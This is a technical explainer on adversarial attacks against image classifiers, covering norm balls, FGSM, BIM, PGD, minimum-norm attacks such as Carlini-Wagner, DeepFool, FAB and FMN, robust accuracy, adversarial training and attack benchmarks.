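# Adversarial attacks inside a norm ball: how FGSM, BIM and PGD bound the change to an input

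## Adversarial samples, norms and balls: the background

An adversarial sample is an input to a machine learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of a pig that a neural network classifies as an airliner after faint noise is added, though a person sees the same pig in both versions.

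The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are standard procedures for making adversarial samples. Each starts from an unaltered input, the original sample, and adds a change called the perturbation, or in some texts the disturbance. Each keeps the altered input inside a ball centred on the original sample, and searches that ball for the point where the model does worst. The ball's radius is the largest change the attacker allows. In this mathematical sense, a ball can be round, a cube or a diamond, depending on how the size of a change is measured.

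### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed number of classes. For an image, the input is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. The images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early research, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each is therefore a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space, and the distance between two images is the distance between their points.

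The classifiers here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. It has many adjustable numbers, the weights (written θ), which training sets. The last layer usually produces a probability for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct class is y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.61. Training lowers the average loss over many examples. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program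 then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

An attack uses the same calculation, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers, and continuing past the first layer gives the input gradient, which has one entry for every number in the image. If the entry for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is −5, the attacker lowers the pixel instead, and a decrease of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. These approximations are good near the point where the attacker computed the gradient and less reliable further away.

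### The discovery of 2013

People had fooled classifiers on purpose before anyone tried it on deep networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got past linear spam filters by changing the text of e-mails. In attacks of that kind, the attacker could rewrite as much of the message as needed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that networks with excellent scores on image recognition misclassify images after changes too small for a person to see. They chose a wrong class, then searched for the smallest perturbation that would move an image into it. In one set of pictures of quite different things, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich.

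Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs "adversarial examples", which is still the most common term. They also found that random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation, so poor image quality alone does not explain the failure. An image made to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks with a different design or different training data. Their search used a general-purpose optimisation routine and was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with FGSM, which needs a single gradient.

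### Norms and balls

To call a perturbation small, one needs a measure of its size. A norm is a function that gives a vector (a list of numbers) a length. The l_p norms are a family of such functions, one for each value of p from 1 upwards:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Some texts write the l_p norm as l_n or L_p. One reason to prefer l_p to l_n is that, in the formula above, n is already the number of entries in the vector.

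Setting p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute values, and p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line length, as in Pythagoras's theorem. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm equals that absolute value. This limit is called the l_infinity norm. For example, in a three-pixel image with values from 0 to 255, a perturbation that raises one pixel by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the last alone is δ = (3, −4, 0). Its norm at p = 10 is 4.02, close to the limit of 4.

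The distance between two images is the norm of their difference. A norm ball is the set of all points whose distance from a chosen centre is at most a chosen radius, so it includes the inside as well as the surface. One can draw the ball for an image of two pixels, since it has only two dimensions.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for (3, −4, 0) | Points within 1 of the centre, in two dimensions |
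|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 norm | Add up the absolute values | 7 | A diamond with its corners on the axes |
| l_2 norm | Take the square root of the sum of squares | 5 | A round disc |
| l_infinity norm | Take the largest absolute value | 4 | A square with its sides parallel to the axes |
| l_0 count | Count the entries that are not zero | 2 | The two axes, without end |

In two dimensions, the balls of radius 1 centred at (0, 0) are a diamond for the l_1 norm, a disc for the l_2 norm and a square for the l_infinity norm. The point (0.6, 0.6) has an l_1 norm of 1.2, an l_2 norm of 0.85 and an l_infinity norm of 0.6, so it lies outside the diamond but inside the disc and the square. The point (0.8, 0.8) has an l_2 norm of 1.13, so it lies outside the disc too, and only the square contains it. Whether a change is within the limit can therefore depend on the norm.

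The l_0 count is the number of non-zero entries in a vector. It is not a true norm, although people often call it one, because doubling a vector doubles its length under any true norm but leaves this count unchanged. A limit on the l_0 count restricts how many pixels may change but not how much each one changes, so its "ball" in the table extends along the axes without end. For colour images, Serban and colleagues use the convention of counting a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

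### The attack as a maximisation problem

With these pieces the attacker's problem takes one line. Given an original sample x with correct class y, a norm, and a radius ε (also called the perturbation budget):

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attacker keeps the network and the correct answer fixed and looks for the perturbation of length at most ε that makes the loss on the altered input as large as possible. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, states the problem in this form and names l_infinity as the most common norm. Under that norm, each pixel can increase or decrease by at most ε, independently of the others.

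The perturbation δ must lie in a ball of radius ε around zero, or equivalently, the altered input x + δ must lie in a ball of radius ε around x. In *Torchattacks*, the guide to a software library of attacks, Kim (2020) mixes the two descriptions and puts δ itself in the ball around x, which is loose notation for the same problem.

The attacker wants a wrong answer but uses the loss as a proxy, because the loss responds to small changes in the image. Whether the answer is right usually stays the same under a tiny change, so it provides no gradient to follow. Raising the loss does not always produce a wrong answer. In a network with ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the answer is right. A loss above 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so some other class must have more and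 the answer is wrong. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, though they call every image the methods produce "adversarial". On the stricter usage, an altered input is an adversarial sample only if the model gets it wrong.

The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong class t and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) over the same ball, which raises the probability of t. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose many classes include separate breeds of dog, because an untargeted attack there may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class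 to which the network had given the lowest probability on the original sample, which produced mistakes such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

FGSM, BIM and PGD all need the input gradient, which an attacker can compute directly only with the network's design and weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning, calls attacks with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and those with little or none "black-box". It describes the white-box assumption as very strong, but gives a reason to study such attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case. Keeping a model secret does not necessarily protect it, because adversarial samples often carry over from one network to another. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this with a phone app that recognises objects. The app correctly identified a printed photograph of a washer but misclassified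 altered prints, which they had made without access to the app's model.

For a deep network there is no general formula for the exact maximum, since the loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball. The three methods are three ways of getting near it:

- FGSM computes the input gradient once and takes a single step to the edge of an l_infinity ball.
- BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small steps from the original sample, with a fresh gradient each time, and trims back any pixel that has moved by more than ε.
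- PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, also steps repeatedly and returns to the ball whenever it leaves, but it usually begins at a random point inside the ball and works with other norms as well.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test samples that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. The figure means little without the attack, norm and radius used. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, using the l_infinity norm and a radius of 0.25 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, so its robust accuracy was 10.6%.

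Testing a model with an attack can overstate its robustness but cannot understate it. If the attack misses a point in the ball that would have fooled the model, the sample is counted as correctly classified. NIST likewise describes many of the defences in use as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work, without proof, and a new attack may defeat them.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial samples made against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues write it as two problems, one inside the other:

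choose θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The inner problem is the attack and the outer one is ordinary training. For each batch of examples, the program runs an attack on each one against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered inputs as training data. The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights have changed, so its speed matters a lot to the defender. Adversarial training was impractical with the slow search of 2013 and became practical with FGSM.

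When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network in this way, its error on FGSM samples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they also trained it on random noise. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel left the error at 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly between -0.25 and 0.25 left it at 90.4%. Random noise pushes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one. Over hundreds of pixels these effects largely cancel, so the network is seldom trained on inputs that would fool it.

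The 17.9% was measured against a one-step attack, and a stronger attack could have found more errors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained against PGD and tested with many-step attacks in l_infinity balls. Their best networks had robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. These were notable results in 2017, but neither figure applies to a larger radius or a ball of another shape.

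## Why the original sample is the centre, and two ways to use the distance from it

Robust accuracy depends on counting a model's errors, so whoever runs the test needs the right answer for every point that an attack might reach. Nobody has labelled those points. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that asking people to label every attack image would be slow and expensive. He describes the usual substitute, which is to copy the label from a nearby image that already has one. The argument goes like this:

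1. The original sample has a known label, and the label is right.
2. Every point in the ball around the original sample deserves the same label.
3. Any other answer from the model at a point in the ball is therefore a mistake, and no person needs to inspect the image.

The original sample is the centre because it is the only point in the ball that somebody has labelled. Testers apply its label to every other point in the ball, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call "label propagation". This works only if the ball is small enough that the true label never changes inside it. A tester would like to check the model on every possible input, but settles for the ball because labels are available there. Goodfellow adds that the purpose is not to keep the perturbation invisible.

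### When the label or the model is wrong at the centre

Test sets contain some wrong labels. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", a model that recognises the dog loses a point before any attack begins, and a model can earn that point only by answering "cat" everywhere in the ball. If a model answers "cat" on the original photograph but "dog" on a nearby image that an attack finds, the correct answer counts as a failure. With 1% of the labels wrong, a perfect model cannot score above 99%. That hardly affects a comparison between networks at 50% and 60%, but it matters when both are close to 99%.

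The model may also misclassify a correctly labelled sample before any perturbation is added. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) records the smallest adversarial distance for such a sample as 0. The sample counts as an error at every radius, so robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unaltered samples.

Some definitions use no labels and compare the model's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) defines adversarial examples this way. The distance is then measured from the original sample to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes from one class to another. It shows how stable an answer is, whether or not the answer is right. If the model misclassifies the original sample, a small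 change that corrects the answer counts as a successful attack.

### Why the centre stays fixed

BIM and PGD move through a series of points, called iterates, while the ball stays centred on the original sample. Take a pixel with the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 8, and 40 steps that each change the pixel by up to 2. With the ball fixed around the original sample, the pixel stays between 92 and 108. If the ball were instead re-centred on each new iterate, a step of 2 would never leave it, so the limit would have no effect and the pixel could reach 180.

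In general, write x₀ for the original sample, x_T for the point after T steps and α for the greatest length of a step. By the triangle inequality, the distance covered is at most the sum of the steps:

‖x_T − x₀‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₀‖ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + … + ‖x_T − x_{T−1}‖ ≤ Tα

An attack that takes T steps of length α moves the sample a distance of Tα if all the steps point the same way. Some attacks use settings that keep this distance within the radius. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of size 1.6/255 and a radius of 16/255, so Tα equals the radius. With more steps or longer ones, Tα would exceed the radius, and only the fixed centre would guarantee that the total change stays within it.

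The centre must also stay fixed for the argument that a small change preserves the label. If pixels run from 0 to 1, no two images are further apart than 1 in the l_infinity norm, so ten steps of 0.1 can lead from any image to any other. If we assumed that every iterate had the same label as all images within 0.1 of it, a photograph of a pig would end up with the same label as a photograph of an airliner. For the same reason, PGD keeps the ball centred on the original sample even when it starts from a random point.

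### Attackers who need no original sample

Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers play by these rules. They reviewed the literature on defences against small perturbations, and nearly every paper assumed an attacker who receives a randomly drawn sample and may change it only within a norm ball. They then compared this with what attackers of real systems can do:

| Limit on the attacker | Given a starting sample? | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
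|---|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to detect the change | Yes | No convincing case found |
| The content must survive | Yes | An illegal stream of a boxing match, which viewers will watch even if it is cropped |
| The input must not look suspicious | No | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards look on |
| The input must carry some content | No | An advertisement in a spam image composed from scratch |
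| None | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Even where a starting sample exists, a small perturbation may be a poor choice of attack. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also submit unaltered samples until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered samples. Goodfellow reports that one ImageNet defence is preferable to an undefended network only if at least 7.1% of inputs are adversarial.

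Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence for l_infinity balls on that dataset. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit readable. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line at a random angle across the image and needed a median of six tries to produce an error.

Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, accepts that the norm ball is a "toy game" but defends it as a tool for basic research rather than a model of real attacks. For the argument about labels, this answers the objection, because an error inside the ball is still an error whether or not a real attacker would look for it. But it means that a high score is weak evidence of security. Researchers had hoped that methods that solved the toy problem would work more widely, but Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018 the best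 ones had not.

### A limit on the distance, or the smallest distance

FGSM, BIM and PGD treat the distance from the original sample as a limit and look for the highest loss within it. Another family of attacks makes the distance the thing to minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ

An attack can use the distance from the original sample in two ways. It can set a maximum distance and search within it for an input that the model misclassifies, or it can search for the smallest distance at which a misclassified input exists. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. In both, the altered input must also stay in the pixel range.

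With perfect attacks, both would give the same result at any radius ε, because the ball contains a misclassified point exactly when the smallest adversarial distance is at most ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that computing this distance is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Exact methods exist for some networks but are too slow for large ones. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this distance, because the nearest misclassified point may be much closer than the one the attack found.

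### Penalties: L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner

Requiring the model's answer to be wrong gives no gradient to follow, so in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues replaced this requirement with a penalty. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from its gradients, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss for a chosen wrong class. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the method found adversarial samples reliably.

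Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty but changed its form. The l_2 version of their attack is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is zero or less exactly when the network gives the target class. One of their choices for f is the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, with negative results replaced by zero. The scores are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

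The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing a wrong answer relative to keeping the perturbation short. Suppose an image has a single pixel and f = max(1 − 2δ, 0), so the decision boundary is at δ = 0.5. With c = 0.2, the sum is smallest at δ = 0.2, where the model still classifies the image correctly. With c = 0.5 or more, the sum is smallest at δ = 0.5. On a real network, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but in the latter case the perturbations were longer than necessary.

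They therefore repeat the minimisation with different values of c, using binary search to find a good one. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for every w, and search over w instead. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others.

### Steps to a flat boundary: DeepFool and FAB

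DeepFool avoids the penalty by pretending that the decision boundary is flat. At the current point it replaces the score of each class with a linear approximation. If y is the correct class, k is another class and f_y and f_k are their scores, the l_2 distance to the boundary between them is then:

(f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the wrong class, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink per unit of distance. DeepFool computes the distance for every wrong class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats the calculation from there until the network misclassifies the input.

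For example, take an image of two pixels in which the correct class leads by 2 and the difference between the gradients is (3, 4). The l_2 norm of (3, 4) is 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away and the step is (0.24, 0.32). This step reduces the lead by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, to zero. For other norms, Croce and Hein put the dual norm in the denominator, which is the most a linear function can increase from the centre of a unit ball of the original norm. For l_infinity perturbations the dual norm is the l_1 norm, here 7, so the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29.

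A real decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool usually needs several steps. Each is the shortest step from the latest iterate, but their sum need not be the shortest route from the original sample. DeepFool has no mechanism for moving back towards the original, and it stops at the first misclassified point. Croce and Hein found that it typically goes further than necessary.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's flat approximation of the decision boundary but also uses the original sample as the centre. At each step, it finds the point on the approximate boundary nearest to the current iterate and the point nearest to the original sample, then moves to a weighted average of the two. After reaching a misclassified point, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original sample and continues from there. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the best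 adversarial sample for a closer one. In tests on an MNIST network, each of these additions brought an improvement over DeepFool.

### A ball that grows and shrinks: DDN and FMN

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) takes steps inside a ball, much like PGD, but changes the radius ε as it goes. It works in the l_2 norm and always rescales the perturbation to a length of exactly ε. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends the idea to the l_1 and l_infinity norms and the l_0 count, and allows the perturbation to be anywhere in the ball.

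FMN works with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means that the model is wrong. The attack starts at the original sample with a radius of zero, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current point.
2. If the model is right and the attack has not yet found an adversarial sample, set the radius to the current length of the perturbation plus the estimated distance to the boundary. This estimate is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient, as in the calculation above.
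3. If the model is right but the attack found an adversarial sample earlier, multiply the radius by 1 + γ, where γ is a small number.
4. If the model is wrong, record the perturbation if it is the shortest so far. Then multiply the radius by 1 − γ, or reduce it to the shortest recorded length if that is smaller still.
5. Move the perturbation by a step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest.
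6. If the result lies outside the ball, project it back, then trim any pixel that has left the pixel range.

Both γ and the step size shrink as the search goes on, and the attack returns the shortest adversarial perturbation it found. Suppose it finds an adversarial sample when the radius is 0.5 and γ is 0.05. The radius falls to 0.475. If the model is still wrong there, the radius falls to about 0.451, and if the model is then right, the radius rises to about 0.474. As γ shrinks, these changes get smaller and the search closes in on a point on the boundary. The radius changes throughout, but the ball used for the projection in step 6 is always centred on the original sample.

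Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 samples from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l_infinity attacks, the median l_2 distance was 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The differences were much larger on other networks. On one MNIST network, the median l_1 distance was 1.96 for FMN and 109.4 for FAB, so testing with FAB alone would have made the network seem more than fifty times as robust as testing with FMN. But on that same network, DDN found shorter l_2 perturbations than FMN, with a median of 0.79 against 0.94.

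### From distances to a curve

A fixed-radius attack gives robust accuracy at one radius, and a tester who wants another figure usually has to run it again. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance d(x) for each sample, and from these distances one can read off the robust accuracy at every radius:

robust accuracy at ε = share of samples with d(x) > ε

Suppose an attack on ten images finds l_infinity distances of 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15, in units of 1/255. At radius 0 the robust accuracy is 90%, because the model already misclassifies one image. At radius 4 it is 60%, because six distances are above 4. It falls to 40% at radius 8 and 0% at radius 15. Each distance is an upper bound on the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low.

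The whole curve matters because the curves of two models can cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares a CIFAR-10 network trained on l_infinity perturbations with one trained on three norms at once. At the usual l_2 radius of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 71.1% and the second 58.9%, but the second has the higher robust accuracy at larger radii. The paper also ranks 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of l_2 radii, and 17 of them move by at least five places as the radius changes.

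Attacks can also change rank depending on whether we compare them at the same radius or the same success rate. Dai and colleagues studied perturbations made on one network and used against others. At a single radius, the attacks that succeeded more often were also more visible. When the researchers varied the radius and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks were less visible on almost all their measures.

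### Which attacks come closest to the minimum

Nobody knows the true minimum distance for a large network, so AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares each attack with the best result from any attack. It runs 102 implementations of 20 attacks against nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per sample. For fixed-radius attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest radius at which they succeed. It then takes the smallest distance any attack found for each sample and draws the curve of robust accuracy from these distances.

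An attack's score, called its optimality, depends on the area under its own curve, A, and the area under the best curve, A*. Let B be the accuracy on unaltered samples multiplied by the radius at which the best curve reaches zero. Then:

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

For example, if B = 9, A = 5 and A* = 4, optimality is 4/5, or 80%. No attack scored 100%, which would require matching the best known distance on every sample.

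The highest scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for the l_0 count (σ-zero), 93.2% for l_1 (PDPGD), 92.9% for l_2 (DDN and APGD, tied) and 97.6% for l_infinity (a targeted form of APGD). BIM scored 94.6% for l_infinity and FGSM 62.9%. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and its scores show that a fixed-radius method can compete when a separate search chooses the radius. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistent leaders.

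An attack's implementation can matter as much as the attack itself. For the l_1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in ART, a widely used library. The ART version restarted from five random points instead of one and used up its allowance before it could try smaller radii, a weakness that can't be seen from the result alone.

Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest perturbation any of them found. They compared the combination with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard test at a single radius. They chose the combination using 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, with 12,000 passes per sample. Over the whole curve, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for l_1, 12 for l_2 and 10 for l_infinity.

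These scores somewhat favour the new method, because the best known distances came from the same pool of attacks as the combination, and the AutoAttack curve was drawn as straight lines between ten measured radii. A direct comparison at the standard radius avoids both problems. There the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for l_2 and 10 for l_1, but on only 5 for l_infinity, where AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average. AutoAttack also needed fewer passes, averaging at most 6,691 per sample on any of these networks under l_infinity. AutoAttack is still the better choice for a test at one l_infinity radius, while the combination measures robustness more fully across radii. However, all the attacks in the combination rely on gradients, so a defence that hides or distorts its gradients could still score too well.

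## One step to the edge of the ball: the fast gradient sign method

For each sample, FGSM runs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the input gradient. It needs no more passes because it replaces the loss with a simpler function whose maximum over the ball has an exact formula.

### From the loss to the sign of the gradient

Write g for the input gradient at the original sample x, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n numbers in the input. For a small perturbation δ:

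L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The right-hand side is the linear approximation of the loss. Its first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize the sum g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

Because the l_infinity norm limits each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the pixel makes no difference and FGSM leaves it alone. Together these choices give the FGSM perturbation:

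δ = ε · sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. If no entry of g is zero, the altered input is at a corner of the l_infinity ball, with every pixel changed by the maximum allowed amount. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

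### The steepest step in other norms

In an l_2 ball the pixels share one limit, so a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. The sum g · δ equals ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between them. The sum is largest when δ points the same way as g and has the full length ε, so the best step is εg/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe this method as a close relative of FGSM and credit it to Miyato and colleagues.

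In an l_1 ball, the absolute changes can total at most ε. Each unit of change to pixel i can raise the linearized loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker does best to put all of ε on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. If several pixels tie, the attacker can divide ε among them in any proportion, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, give one formula for every p above 1:

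δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how much the size of each gradient entry affects the step. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the step is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and only the signs of the entries matter, which gives FGSM. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and every entry of the step except the largest shrinks to zero.

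Take an input of four pixels with gradient g = (4, −2, 2, 1) and radius ε = 0.1:

| Norm | Steepest step | Increase in the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| l_4 | (0.085, −0.067, 0.067, 0.053) | 0.66 |
| l_2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 |
| l_1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

For example, the l_2 step gives 4 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.5. At equal radius, the l_infinity ball contains all the others and so gives the attacker more changes to choose from, which means a larger gain is not evidence that l_infinity attacks are better.

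The same calculation appears in training, where the weights change and the input stays fixed. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that steepest descent in the l_infinity norm changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of its gradient entry. The common training algorithm AdamW does the same without its averaging and weight decay.

### The dual norm: what the step gains

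Dividing the gains in the table by 0.1 gives 9, 6.6, 5 and 4. The 9 is the l_1 norm of the gradient, the 5 is its l_2 norm and the 4 is its l_infinity norm. Each is the dual norm of g for the ball in question:

dual norm of g = the largest value of g · u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1

The dual of the l_p norm is the l_q norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. The l_infinity and l_1 norms are therefore each other's duals, and the l_2 norm is its own. By Hölder's inequality, |g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, so no perturbation in the ball gives a larger g · δ than the steepest step. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to a first approximation, an l_p attack of radius ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q.

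Adversarial training on inputs perturbed by steepest steps roughly minimises the network's ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖_q, so the network learns to keep its input gradient g small. For FGSM, the penalty uses the l_1 norm of the gradient.

The dual norm also explains the distance that DeepFool and FAB compute to a flat decision boundary. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the score f(x) = w · x + b and chooses a class by its sign. A perturbation of length r can change the score by at most r‖w‖_q, so it can first reach the boundary when r‖w‖_q = |f(x)|:

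l_p distance to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

The formula is older than research on deep networks. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used a closed-form formula for projecting a point onto a plane, valid in any norm, to find planes that separate two sets of points.

With weights w = (4, −2, 2, 1) and a score of 0.45, the boundary is 0.45/9 = 0.05 away in the l_infinity norm, 0.45/5 = 0.09 away in l_2 and 0.45/4 = 0.1125 away in l_1. An attacker with a radius of 0.1 can therefore change the answer in the l_infinity and l_2 balls, but not in the l_1 ball.

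### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. With the two classes written as y = 1 and y = −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))). This loss rises whenever y(w · x + b) falls, and that quantity is linear in x. FGSM lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation in the l_infinity ball can achieve, so the largest loss in the ball is exactly:

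log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

The loss is still curved, so the linear approximation gives an inaccurate estimate of how much it will rise, but it gives the right perturbation at every radius.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. The signs of the weights are the same for every input, so the attack added one fixed pattern to all the 3s and its negative to all the 7s.

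### Many small changes in the same direction

A small limit on each pixel can still allow a large change in a model's output because the effects of many small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues, who justify the limit by the limited precision of digital images, show this with a linear model. If the model has n weights with a mean absolute value of m, FGSM changes its score by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the l_infinity length of the perturbation stays at ε. With ε = 0.25, m = 0.05 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the score moves by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, although each pixel contributes only 0.0125 on average.

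Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes largely cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.25 at random and all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical change in the score is εm√n, here 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35. FGSM changes the score 28 times as much because it chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that they all push the score in the same direction.

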